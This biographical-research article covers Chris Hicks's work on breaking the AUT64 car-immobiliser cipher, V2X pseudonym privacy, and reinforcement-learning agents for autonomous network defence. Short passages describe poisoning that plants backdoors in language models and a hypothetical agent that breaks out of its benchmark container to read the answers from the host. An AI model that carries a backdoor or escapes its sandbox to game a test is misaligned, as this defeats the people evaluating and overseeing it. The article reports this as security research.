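# Chris Hicks: career and research in AI security and autonomous cyber defence

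## Career: from car security to AI for cyber defence

Chris Hicks is a computer security researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. He and Vasilios Mavroudis have led the institute's AI for Cyber Defence research centre (AICD). The centre mainly studies autonomous cyber defence, in which software chooses and carries out responses to attacks on a computer network without waiting for a human analyst. Hicks came to this field from cryptography. As a doctoral student, he helped break the cipher used in the keys of several makes of car. More recently, he has studied how attackers can corrupt an AI system through its training data, and he helped show that 250 malicious documents could plant hidden behaviour in a large language model.

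### The cipher in the car key

Hicks received his PhD from the University of Birmingham in 2020. Tom Chothia and Flavio Garcia supervised it, and the defence electronics company L3-TRL funded it. On its page *Professor Flavio Garcia*, the university credits Garcia with discovering vulnerabilities in widely used contactless smart cards, vehicle immobilisers and remote door keys.

In *Cryptographic key management for the vehicles of tomorrow*, Hicks (2020) wrote that car makers were connecting their vehicles to the internet, but that the industry had "historically failed to use secure cryptography or appropriate key management techniques", and he saw no sign of improvement. He supported this criticism with an attack on a real product, then proposed two designs for cars that exchange messages on the road.

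The product was an immobiliser, which stops an engine from starting unless the right key is present. The EU has required one in new cars since 1995. A unit near the ignition checks by radio that a chip in the key, the transponder, holds the right secret. In *Dismantling the AUT64 Automotive Cipher*, Hicks, Garcia and Oswald (2018) reverse-engineered an immobiliser system used in Mazda, Ford and Proton vehicles from roughly 1998 to 2006. Its security depended on AUT64, a proprietary cipher whose full workings nobody had published. Volkswagen Group had also used AUT64 in the remote door keys of most of its cars between about 2004 and 2009.

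The team used a standard programmer to read the firmware from the microcontroller in a Mazda immobiliser box, located the cryptographic routines in a disassembler, and rebuilt the AUT64 cipher in Python and C. An AUT64 key has three parts. Two were stored in the microcontroller's memory, and the box calculated the third from an identity number that the car key transmits at the start of every exchange.

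A 120-bit key sounds like ample protection. If every combination of bits were a usable key, a thief would face 2^120 possibilities, or about 10^36. But 120 is the space the key takes up in memory, which is a different thing from the number of distinct keys:

- 32 bits are a free string, so they do count in full.
- 24 bits store an ordering of eight items. There are only 8! = 40,320 such orderings, worth about 15 bits.
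- 64 bits store an ordering of sixteen items. There are 16! of those, worth about 44 bits.

That reduces the total to about 2^91.5 without relying on any flaw. A search of that size is still infeasible, so the attacks needed more than this reduction.

AUT64's design made it easier to attack. The cipher scrambles a 64-bit block in repeated rounds, and each round alters only one of the block's eight bytes, so it takes eight rounds to change every byte once. The step that mixes the key into the data reads its values from a fixed table, which returns zero whenever either input is zero. An attacker who can choose what the cipher encrypts can therefore control this step and recognise its output. Hicks and colleagues could recover parts of the key separately using integral cryptanalysis, which looks for patterns in the cipher's outputs for sets of related inputs. This reduced the effective security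 of the eight-round version to less than 58 bits.

The manufacturer's handling of keys weakened security further. Anyone who has extracted the formula from one immobiliser box can compute the 32-bit part from the number that the car key broadcasts, so those bits add no security. For the ordering of eight items, each manufacturer chose from only sixteen options and used one for a whole family of vehicles. That leaves sixteen options times the 16! orderings of the last part, or about 2^48.3 combinations, which matches the worst-case complexity the team published for the 24-round version.

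| Version of AUT64 | Plaintext-ciphertext pairs needed | Encryptions, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 8 rounds | 512 | 2^37.3 (about 170 billion) |
| 24 rounds | 2 | 2^48.3 (about 350 trillion) |

A plaintext-ciphertext pair is one input to the cipher and its output. In most cases the eight-round attack finished within milliseconds on an ordinary laptop. The Mazda box ran 24 rounds, which made the search much heavier but still feasible. The search may take less computing in practice than the table suggests, because the team had strong indications that much of the key was the same across a manufacturer's vehicles. If so, the attack would need only one radio exchange with the car key and negligible computing. The extra rounds made the cipher harder to attack, but they could not make up for key parts that were public or shared.

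### Privacy for cars that exchange messages

The two designs in the thesis concern V2X ("vehicle to everything"), in which cars broadcast safety messages to each other and to roadside equipment. Each car signs its messages and holds a certificate that lets other cars check that they come from a genuine vehicle. Anyone with a few radio receivers could track a car that always used the same certificate, so cars use short-lived certificates called pseudonyms. Changing pseudonyms more often improves privacy but means each car has to obtain more of them.

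IFAL, short for "issue first, activate later", addresses that problem. Eric Verheul, Hicks and Garcia published it in 2019 as an improvement to the leading European standard. An authority issues certificates in advance, but the car can use them only once they are activated. According to Hicks, this removes the trade-off between how long a car keeps a pseudonym and how much data it must receive.

Under IFAL, a dishonest authority that issues pseudonyms may be able to work out which ones belong to which car, especially if several authorities pool their records. Hicks and Garcia designed VDAA, published in 2020, to address this problem. It adapts direct anonymous attestation, which lets a device prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. A car can then sign under pseudonyms that nobody can link to one another, even if certificate authorities are dishonest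 or collude. The signatures use ECDSA, a common standard.

### The move to the Turing

By 2022 Hicks had turned to autonomous network defence and was publishing from the Turing. That spring, Myles Foley, Hicks, Kate Highnam and Mavroudis presented a poster, *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, at a conference in Nagasaki, where it won the best poster award. It described the agent that had won the first CAGE Challenge, a public competition for software that defends a simulated network.

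Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent picks an action, then receives an observation of its surroundings and a number called the reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. In security applications, the learner is usually a blue agent, which defends a simulated computer network by scanning machines, restoring them or blocking access. A red agent plays the attacker, and some simulators add green agents to represent ordinary users.

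In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent which learns only from interaction does not depend on prior human knowledge, and that this matters because attackers often exploit the assumptions people made when they designed a system. AUT64 is a fair example of such an assumption, and the argument may explain why a cryptographer would want such an agent. They also take seriously the argument's obvious limit, which is that somebody has to design the simulator and the reward, and the agent learns whatever assumptions those contain.

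Learning from data also creates a new vulnerability. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model's training data to change its behaviour. This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. A backdoored defender could pass every ordinary test and then do nothing to stop an attacker who uses the trigger.

### The research centre and its funders

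Hicks and Mavroudis built their programme inside the Turing's defence and security work. In 2023, Imperial College London described Hicks as a principal research scientist and co-lead of the AI for Cyber Defence (AICD) Research Group; later descriptions call it a research centre. In a recruitment notice posted by C2D3, a data science centre at the University of Cambridge, the Turing described AICD as a national hub for research where AI and cyber security meet (*Research Associate, Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*). Its stated aim was to deliver the science needed for "autonomous and resilient cyber defence" by applying existing algorithms to open security problems and advancing AI itself where those algorithms fell short.

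The money has come largely from British state security bodies. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, funded the Turing programme that supported the 2022 poster. It also supported *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024), by Isaac Symes Thompson, Alberto Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis. Caron's funding came from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, is also a partner, according to *Tom Jeffery*, London Tech Week's biography of a co-director of the Turing's defence and national security work. These organisations have their own networks to protect, which helps to explain why the group puts so much effort into whether its agents would work outside a simulator.

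In October 2025, Claridge (2025) reported in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* that the Turing had relaunched its research after a series of resignations and a large reorganisation, with defence and national security among its main priorities. Computer Weekly listed AICD among the institute's existing work in the area. UK Research and Innovation, the public funding body, later announced in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* that significant change was still necessary, and set September 2026 as the date for a plan.

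It is unclear whether AICD continues as a separate centre. In a job advertisement of August 2026, the Alan Turing Institute described a new programme "building on the successes of" AICD, which could add to the centre or replace it. The programme is about critical national infrastructure such as energy and water, where old control systems often cannot take security updates without disrupting operations or losing their safety certification. Its researchers are to build agents that harden such systems against known vulnerabilities, and to test the agents in virtual copies of the equipment. Large language models will drive these agents, unlike the small learning agents of 2022.

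Hicks was still at the Turing in mid-2026. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), a paper on how rewards shape a defending agent, lists it as the affiliation of all three. He was a principal scientist in 2023, and an undated profile for AI UK, an Alan Turing Institute event, calls him "Theme Lead, AI for Cyber Defence". In the profile, he states a long-term ambition to "transform the science of computer security" using deep reinforcement learning and large language models.

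### Collaborators

Hicks writes almost everything with others, often the same people. His most regular co-author is Mavroudis, who co-leads AICD and co-wrote most of its papers. Mavroudis's own interests lean more towards attack. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation where he is an affiliate, says in its profile *Vasilios Mavroudis* that he leads the Turing's research on AI cyber risks. He also led the section on cyber offence in two editions of the International AI Safety Report.

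Elizabeth Bates, also at the Turing, has been first author on the group's studies of rewards since 2023. She and Hicks share equal credit on the 2026 paper. Foley was a doctoral student at Imperial College London, working under Sergio Maffeis on reinforcement learning for web and network security, when he joined the Turing as a visiting "enrichment" student. On his personal page, *Myles L. Foley*, he dates this to November 2021 and describes wins in the first and third CAGE Challenges. By 2026 he was affiliated with the Turing. Highnam worked with the group on the 2022 poster and on a 2023 paper, with Hicks as first author, about defending drone communication networks.

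Cardiff University lists Sanyam Vyas as a PhD researcher on automated cyber defence, funded by Airbus and the UK's engineering research council. He wrote a systematic review of the field with Mavroudis and Pete Burnap, and worked with Hicks and others on a survey of the mistakes researchers make when they apply deep reinforcement learning to security. Ed Chapman, at the Turing, built r3ace with Hicks and Mavroudis, a simulator in which events happen in continuous time instead of in turns.

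The group also works on problems outside network defence. Shae McFadden, who divides his time between the Turing and two London universities, has led papers with Hicks on detecting malicious software as it changes over time and on finding queries that can overload a web service. Hicks and colleagues wrote the 2026 paper on simulators with co-authors from Microsoft, the US National Security Agency, Cornell and Vanderbilt. The paper grew out of an online workshop for 25 specialists in November 2025.

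### Talks and recent work on testing

Hicks's main public appearances have been to specialist audiences:

- In 2023 he spoke at a one-day symposium at Imperial College London on machine learning and cyber security. The other invited speakers were Vijay Bolina and Mikel Rodriguez of DeepMind.
- In 2024 he and Mavroudis were guests on the Turing Podcast. Podbean, which hosts the episode, gives its theme as how far intelligent agents can manage and defend a computer network.
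- In August 2024 he spoke at Black Hat USA, a large security conference in Las Vegas. His biography there, Black Hat's *Chris Hicks*, describes the centre's work on autonomous agents as "CAGE fighting", after the competition.
- He has also appeared at AI UK, as theme lead for AI for Cyber Defence.
- On 6 November 2025 he gave a fifteen-minute talk in a seminar series of the Isaac Newton Institute, a mathematics institute in Cambridge. The listing is Talks.cam's *Reinforcement Learning and Cyber Security*.

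In April 2026 he joined about two dozen other researchers in Germany for Schloss Dagstuhl's *Autonomous AI Agents in Computer Security*, a week-long workshop on agents as both attackers and defenders. An article on how to test such agents came out of the workshop a month later. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that can find security flaws may also find flaws in the test. It gives a hypothetical example in which a benchmark locks an agent in an isolated container with some flawed programs. The agent breaks out, reads the answers from the host machine and gets full marks without analysing any of the programs.

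The thinking resembles that of the AUT64 work, where the easiest attack exploited the key management. The remedies also come from ordinary security practice. One is to plant random values where an honest agent would have no reason to look, and to distrust the score of any agent that reproduces them. Another is to pay for an attack on the benchmark before relying on it. If an agent told to cheat still fails after, say, $10,000 of computing, the testers can treat the benchmark as secure enough to use. Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that this is no guarantee, and the attack would have to be repeated as agents improve.

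## Software agents that defend a network

*Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023) defines autonomous cyber defence as the methods, models and agents that "actively respond to cyber attacks without the need for human intervention". An intrusion detection system raises an alarm about suspicious activity, and a person then decides what to do. An autonomous defender might respond itself by killing a malicious process, restoring a machine to a clean state or planting a decoy.

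*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) describes playbooks, already in production use, that isolate or rebuild a machine as soon as a known signature appears. Playbooks also work without a person, so the definition above, read literally, covers them too. However, a playbook ties a fixed response to a trigger, while a defending agent should choose its response according to the state of the whole network. The choice matters because isolating or rebuilding a machine disrupts its users even when the alarm was false. Most researchers in the field try to learn the rule for choosing by reinforcement learning. A human expert can also write the rule, and in one of the studies below the hand-written version did far better.

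### One step in the CAGE 2 simulator

The CAGE Challenges come from TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. They run on CybORG, a cyber gym that Australian defence researchers built. According to Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, the first challenge drew four entries and the second, CAGE 2, drew 20. Many later papers use CAGE 2 as their test.

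The CAGE 2 network belongs to an imaginary factory and has 13 hosts in three subnets. The first subnet holds five user machines. The second holds three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine. The third holds three operational hosts and the operational server, which keeps the factory running. Firewalls block direct connections from the first subnet to the third, so an attacker who starts on a user machine has to go through the second subnet to reach the third.

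*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) breaks the attack into five steps. The red agent finds the hosts on a subnet, finds the services running on one of them, exploits a weakness in a service, raises its access to administrator level, and disrupts the host. It begins each game with a foothold on one user machine, and the blue agent cannot remove that foothold.

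At every step the blue agent receives an observation. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which the observation is a string of 52 bits, four for each host. Two of the four record whether the agent has seen the attacker scan or exploit the host, and the other two record the attacker's level of access. The bits can be wrong or out of date because they reflect only what the agent has detected.

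The agent then picks one of 145 actions. Two of them, doing nothing and monitoring the whole network, need no target. Each of the other 143 applies one of eleven kinds of action to one of the 13 hosts. The agent can analyse a host, remove an intruder, restore the host to a clean state, or plant one of eight kinds of decoy.

If the red agent has just broken into an enterprise server and has only ordinary user access, the blue agent can evict it without penalty by choosing "remove". If the blue agent waits a step, the red agent may gain administrator access. Then "remove" fails and only "restore" works, which loses the blue agent one point. The simulator plays out both agents' moves, with some chance of failure, and returns a new observation and a reward. The reward is never positive, so a perfect score is zero. The blue agent loses a small amount for each machine under the red agent's full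 control and ten points whenever the red agent disrupts the operational server.

Training repeats this loop over millions of steps and adjusts the agent's neural network to make actions that led to better totals more likely. This is hard because the benefit of an action may come much later. For example, the blue agent takes one step to plant a decoy, which usually uses up at least two of the red agent's steps, but only if the red agent eventually attacks it.

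The three red agents in CAGE 2 all follow fixed rules. B-line is given the layout of the network and moves directly towards the operational server. Meander is given no information in advance and tries to take over every host in one subnet before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether the defender can leave a healthy network alone.

### Specialists and a controller

Hicks and his colleagues won the first CAGE Challenge with an agent that TTCP's *cage challenge* page lists under the team name Mindrake. That challenge used a similar 13-host network but gave the defender fewer actions. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* describes the agent's three learned parts. The team trained one specialist against B-line and another against Meander, then trained a controller to choose between the two at every step. All three parts used proximal policy optimisation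 (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can shift the policy. The specialists also earned a "curiosity" bonus for trying actions whose outcomes they could not yet predict.

The organisers ran each entry against the three attackers in games of 30, 50 and 100 steps. Mindrake won, though there were only four entries. Its worst average score was -8.09, against B-line over 100 steps, and its mean over all nine tests works out at about -2.8. A defender loses ten points for each step in which the operational server is disrupted, so disruption must have been rare, although it could still have happened in individual games.

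The team's own follow-up test is more informative, because it set each specialist against the attacker it had not trained on:

| Blue agent | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist trained against B-line | -10.80 | -61.05 |
| Specialist trained against Meander | -38.52 | -7.06 |
| Controller choosing between them | -11.01 | -5.84 |
| Random choice between them | -41.68 | -33.52 |

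The controller nearly matched the better specialist against B-line and slightly beat it against Meander. But each specialist did several times worse against the unfamiliar attacker, even though the network was the same.

Hicks made 63 of the 133 recorded changes to the code repository, more than anyone else, according to Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source projects. Such counts give only a rough indication of who did what, because they measure activity and cannot show who had the ideas.

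In *Inroads*, Foley, Hicks and others applied the same design to CAGE 2 and found that the learned controller performed poorly. After four steps, it identified B-line correctly 76.8% of the time but never identified Meander. To see why, the team recorded each attacker's actions and drew them as graphs. Meander's opening moves spread across several hosts, while B-line followed one path inwards.

That suggested a one-line rule that the attacker is Meander if it scans two different hosts within the first four steps. The team also built a bandit, a small learning system that keeps a running estimate of the best guess for each sequence of observations it has encountered. Both methods identified the attacker correctly every time. With improved specialists as well, the average score over 100 steps rose from -18.49 to about -13 against B-line, and from -47.60 to about -17.5 against Meander.

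Foley and colleagues also used explanation to check what the specialists had learned. They hid one kind of information at a time and measured how much performance dropped. Without the bits that record the attacker's access to each host, the Meander specialist's average reward fell to -781.23. Without the bits that record scanning, it fell only to -44.70. A separate method, which divides credit for each decision among the inputs, gave the same ranking. This is decent evidence that the agents respond to where the intruder is and have not found an unintended way to collect reward. It is weaker evidence that they understand intrusion in general, since the specialists again did badly against the attacker they had not trained against. The controllers' perfect accuracy also depends on having only two active attackers to tell apart.

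### Hand-written rules for drones

The third CAGE Challenge replaced the office network with 18 drones that relay messages for people on the ground, for example after a disaster. Every drone has malware installed at the factory. Once the malware activates on one drone, it can block or intercept messages, flood the network, and spread to neighbouring drones. Each drone has its own blue agent, which can observe only the drone's surroundings, so the defenders have to coordinate.

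For *Canaries and Whistles*, the team wrote a set of rules by hand. Each healthy drone broadcasts its identity number at every step, like a canary singing in a mine. When malware takes over a drone, the signal stops. Neighbours notice the silence, try to block or retake the drone, and pass on a warning (the whistle). The team compared these rules with agents trained by PPO, averaging over 1,000 games of up to 500 steps:

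| Defence | Average score |
|---|---|
| Malware switched off | -355.3 |
| Mixed team of 7 rule-based and 11 learned agents | -1,487.9 |
| Hand-written rules on every drone | -1,577.7 |
| Learned agents that exchange messages | -6,745.3 |
| One simple rule: always remove low-level intruders | -7,396.8 |
| Learned agents without messages | -7,617.8 |
| No defence | -8,292.1 |

Learning from scratch barely improved on doing nothing, and without messages it scored worse than a fixed rule. This was partly because the standard observation covered only the present, while an agent needs to know what a neighbour sent earlier to tell that it has gone silent. When Hicks and colleagues added this kind of memory, the score without messages rose to -6,884.4, but most of the gap remained. Having eighteen agents learn at once also makes the problem unstable, because each agent's teammates keep changing their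 behaviour.

The mixed team avoided this problem by starting with one learner among 17 rule-based agents and gradually adding more. It beat the rules alone by about 90 points, a small gain compared with the gap of 5,000 or more between the rules and pure learning. Results got worse with more than 14 learners. The learners also received an estimate of which neighbours needed repair, computed from the hand-written canary messages. The learned agents therefore succeeded by building on an expert's protocol, which complicates the argument that learning frees a defender from human assumptions.

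### Networks of other sizes

All the office-network agents above trained on one fixed layout. Real networks gain and lose machines all the time, which an ordinary neural network cannot handle because its input has a fixed length. If each machine contributes two numbers, an agent built for ten machines has 20 inputs and none left for an eleventh. Filling unused inputs with zeros lets the agent run on smaller networks, but the same inputs might describe a mail server in one network and a laptop in another, so what the agent learned about them no longer applies.

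In *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks and his co-authors instead gave the agent a list of machines of any length. The same small network converts each machine's data into a vector, and a Transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, relates the machines to one another. To choose a target, the agent computes a query vector *q* for the defender and a key vector *k_i* for each machine *i*. The probability of choosing machine *i* is

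P(i) = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d),

where *d* is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over however many machines there are. A new machine adds one more term to the sum, and the trained weights stay as they are.

The team tested this in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator than CybORG. The blue agent sees how vulnerable each machine is and whether the attacker holds it, and can either harden or restore one machine per step. Its reward is the share of machines that the attacker does not hold, so a perfect game of 100 steps scores 100. When the layout changed with every game, the ordinary agent struggled to learn at all, while the entity-based agent came close to the maximum. On a single fixed layout the two were close. The paper reports that comparison only as training curves, so there is no exact margin to quote. For the entity-based agents it gives average scores over 1,000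 random networks of each size:

| Trained on | Tested on 10 machines | Tested on 20 machines | Tested on 40 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 machines | 93.84 | 96.28 | 97.59 |
| 20 machines | 93.76 | 96.23 | 95.50 |
| 40 machines | 92.85 | 96.25 | 97.60 |

Comparisons are mainly useful within a column, because an attacker who strikes one machine at a time holds a smaller share of a bigger network. The scores within each column are close. An agent trained only on ten-machine networks defended 40 machines about as well as one trained on 40. The averages hide some failures. The agent trained on 40 machines scored as low as 16.1 in a ten-machine game.

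### Fixed attackers, small simulators

An agent that beats two or three scripted attackers in a small simulator may be useless on a real network, and the group's own results support this concern. In *Inroads*, the steadier of the two B-line specialists scored -12.95 against B-line but -269.64 against Meander. The Meander specialist scored -17.71 against Meander, so a good defence was possible, but training against B-line had not produced it.

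Newer agents have a related problem. Rice and colleagues tested the two standard reference defenders for CAGE 4, a larger office network defended by a team of blue agents, against an attacker that had the same set of moves as before but seized machines faster and focused more on damage. Both defenders' losses grew about sixfold, from 187 to 1,116 points for one and from 136 to 843 for the other. The new attacker does more harm, which would raise any defender's losses, so the increase overstates how badly the policies generalise. Rice and colleagues also knew of no defender in production that used reinforcement learning to choose its responses. The simulators have faults too. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) describes some that Hicks helped to repair in CAGE 2.

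An untrained agent can't be allowed to make millions of mistakes on a working network, so it has to learn elsewhere, and the useful question is how much of what it learns will transfer. Researchers have made real progress on handling changes in a network's layout and size. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that networks vary, unlike a chessboard. Its agents receive the network as a graph, so they can take account of machines and connections that were not there in training. In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, Dudman (2025) extends existing agents so they can defend networks of different shapes and sizes without retraining. These agents choose which host to act on using only the kind of alerts that a real intrusion detection system would supply, which removes one unrealistic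 advantage of simulated defenders. The tests still took place in the CybORG simulator.

Transfer to new attackers looks harder, and the entity-based study does not address it, because its attacker behaved the same way throughout. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) adds a generator of CAGE 2 networks with different subnet sizes, and attackers that pursue different targets with or without knowledge of the network's layout. The paper still describes the move from simulated to real networks as a central challenge.

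Large language models are another option because they already have general knowledge of computers and do not have to learn each network from scratch. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on hardening networks by replaying attacks in emulated copies, describes learned policies as opaque and hard to transfer, and presents language-model agents as a way to avoid both problems. It cites a 2023 study in which such models matched or beat purpose-trained agents without any training on the task, but those models played the attacker, and they too ran in a simulator.

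## How rewards and simulators mislead a defending agent

A defending agent learns its behaviour from its simulator and its reward function, the rule that sets the reward after each step. A mistake in either can produce an agent that scores well but defends badly. Since 2023, Hicks and his colleagues have looked for such mistakes, first in rewards and then in simulators as a whole.

### Dense and sparse rewards

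A dense reward function scores many kinds of event. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks and colleagues give typical values such as -2 when an attacker compromises a host, -1 for restoring a host, and +0.1 for doing nothing. A sparse function scores only a few events, so it might give +1 for each step that ends with no host compromised and zero otherwise.

Suppose an alert appears on a laptop with one step of the game left, and the alert is real with probability *p*. Restoring the laptop scores -1, while doing nothing scores 0.1 - 2*p* on average. Restoring is the better choice only if *p* is above 55%, so a well-trained agent would ignore an alert that has a 50% chance of being real. If the designer had set the penalty for ignoring a real alert at -4 instead of -2, the threshold would drop to 27.5%. Both thresholds follow from how the designer weighted harm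 against restoring a machine, perhaps without noticing, rather than from a deliberate security policy. The same threshold would apply to a payroll server unless the designer added separate reward values for it.

The sparse reward avoids setting an arbitrary penalty for restoring the laptop, but only by having no penalty at all. Restoring earns 1 and doing nothing earns 1 - *p*, so the agent restores the laptop on the slightest suspicion.

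CAGE 2's standard reward has the same problem. Bates and colleagues point out that the penalty for restoring a machine is the same as the penalty for leaving a user machine in the attacker's hands for ten steps. The penalty per step is no higher for a compromised operational server than for a compromised enterprise server, although an attacker who controls the operational server is much closer to shutting down the factory.

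Designers use dense rewards because an untrained agent acts almost at random, and frequent feedback helps it learn which actions work. But the extra rewards can also change what the agent learns to do. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if they equal the change in some "potential" assigned to each state. A fixed penalty for restoring a machine does not meet this condition.

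### What happens within a step

Comparing agents trained on different rewards requires a measure that belongs to none of them. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Bates and colleagues propose a ground truth score. Simulators usually calculate the reward at the end of a step, after both sides have moved. If the attacker takes a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward misses the break-in. The new score is the larger of two counts of compromised machines, one taken during the step and one at its end:

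Score(t) = max(m_during, m_end)

In the paper's example, the attacker holds three machines during the step and two at the end, so the score is max(3, 2) = 3. A lower score is better, and zero means the attacker never held a machine.

The reward and the ground truth score can differ widely. When the attacker moved first, agents trained with +1 for each clean step earned a perfect 100 points in games of 100 steps, the same as if nobody had touched the network. Their ground truth score was 0.9, because the attacker briefly held a machine in about 90 of those steps. The agents could not have done better, since this attacker attacked in 90% of steps and never failed.

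### Five rewards, two simulators

The study compared five reward functions:

| Reward | In Yawning Titan | In MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | -1 if every machine is compromised | -1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
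| Dense negative | -1 per compromised machine | Not used |
| Complex dense negative | -1 per compromised machine, plus charges for actions | Standard CAGE 2 reward |

The Yawning Titan networks were lines of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines. The defender could scan the network or restore a machine, and in an extended version could also place decoys. The team tried three orders of play: attacker first, defender first, and a "random" order in which the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row. In MiniCAGE, a faster rebuild of CAGE 2, the attacker was always B-line.

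For every setting, the team trained 25 agents from scratch and tested each one over 1,000 games. Besides the average, it reported conditional value at risk, which here means the average result in the worst 5% of cases. These are the scores for agents trained with PPO. The Yawning Titan figures are for the extended version, averaged over all network sizes and orders of play:

| Reward | Yawning Titan, average | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
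|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | – | – |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, agents trained with the two rewards given for a clean network did far better than those trained with dense rewards. In a network of 50 machines with the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained on each of these two rewards reached the best possible score, and none of the densely rewarded agents did. The densely rewarded agents' performance also fluctuated more during training, by a factor of more than 20 on one measure.

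The sparse negative reward did worst. It penalises only a complete takeover, so the defender has less and less to learn from as it improves. The team also checked whether positive numbers, rather than sparsity, explained the result. On ten machines with decoys and random order, sparse positive scored 0.99, and a version shifted to give 0 for a clean network and -1 otherwise scored 1.22. Dense negative scored 6.33, and a dense reward with positive numbers scored 6.80, so sparsity mattered much more than sign.

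### Where the sparse rewards struggled

The sparse rewards worked partly because every game began with a clean network, so the agents could collect points from the first step. Without decoys and with the defender moving first, the attacker attacked after the defender in 90% of steps, leaving few steps that could end with a clean network. On 50 machines in that setting, the dense rewards did better, averaging 8.30 and 8.77, against 12.68 for sparse positive and 14.31 for sparse positive-negative. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, had already found that dense rewards beat sparse positive in this setting from ten machines upwards. An agent installed on a network that already has an intruder might face a similar shortage of reward.

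The defending agent struggled with random order under every reward. Bates and colleagues regard this order as the most realistic of the three. On a 50-machine network with decoys, the best average was 18.04 compromised machines, over a third of the network.

The MiniCAGE result is much less clear. The lead of sparse positive over the standard reward is small, and the 95% confidence intervals just overlap. The sparse agents also did worse in the worst 5% of cases, which runs against the paper's general claim that sparse rewards give lower-risk policies. The behaviour of the agents in an average game of 100 steps helps to explain why:

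| Count per game | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Attacker's administrator access, enterprise machines | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Attacker's administrator access, user machines | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 |
| Machines restored | 66.33 | 75.18 | 85.58 |

Agents trained with the sparse positive reward mostly confined the attacker to user machines, but the attacker still disrupted the operational server about nine times as often as under the standard reward. Bates and colleagues suggest that further tuning might fix this, and that the standard agents protect the server by sacrificing enterprise machines, which they consider untenable in practice. They may be right, but the ground truth score can't show whether the sacrifice is worthwhile, because it gives a laptop and the operational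 server equal weight. A factory owner might well care more about the server and prefer the agent with the worse score.

When the team rescored the agents with CAGE 2's own reward, the standard agents averaged -0.99 per step, the sparse positive-negative agents -1.01 and the sparse positive agents -1.37. These scores are hard to reconcile with the table above, where the sparse positive agents had far fewer disruptions and restored fewer machines than the sparse positive-negative agents, and so should have lost fewer points. Either the two analyses used different agents or one of them contains an error.

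Bates and colleagues also report that sparse rewards led agents to use costly actions sparingly. That holds in MiniCAGE. But in Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, agents trained on the two better sparse rewards restored a machine in all 100 steps, compared with 88 and 81 restorations for the dense rewards. The illustration above predicts this behaviour when restoring carries no penalty.

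The paper recommends sparse rewards by default when they match the goal and the agent can earn them often, but it does not claim that they are always better. It also acknowledges that real attackers do not take turns and may adapt, and that the ground truth score needs information only a simulator has.

### Faults in the simulators

A good reward does not help much if the simulator applies it wrongly. Emerson and colleagues found that in CAGE 2, only some kinds of break-in reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine. On some machines, the defender's observations often missed the attack. One decoy carried the wrong label, and the defender could not remove another. An agent trained on this version may have learned to work around the faults.

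The team published a repaired version of the simulator and MiniCAGE, together called CybORG++. MiniCAGE is up to about 1,000 times faster when running many games in parallel. To check that it matched the original, the team ran six pairings of scripted attackers and defenders for 500 games each, and the rewards in the two simulators correlated almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the main rules match, but the test would not necessarily reveal a loophole, because scripted defenders do not search for loopholes, unlike defenders in training.

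Rice and colleagues found that the CAGE 4 simulator discards any command sent to a blue agent that is still busy with its last one, yet deducts a point if the discarded command was "restore". The documented observation does not show whether the agent is busy. One reference defender, KEEP, normally checks for this in its own code. When Rice and colleagues switched the check off, KEEP's usual loss of about 190 points per game grew by about 100, almost entirely because of penalties for restorations that never happened. Even with the check on, penalties for restoring made up 41.4% of its loss, although the challenge's published reward tables do not list them.

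### Two parts of the sim-to-real gap

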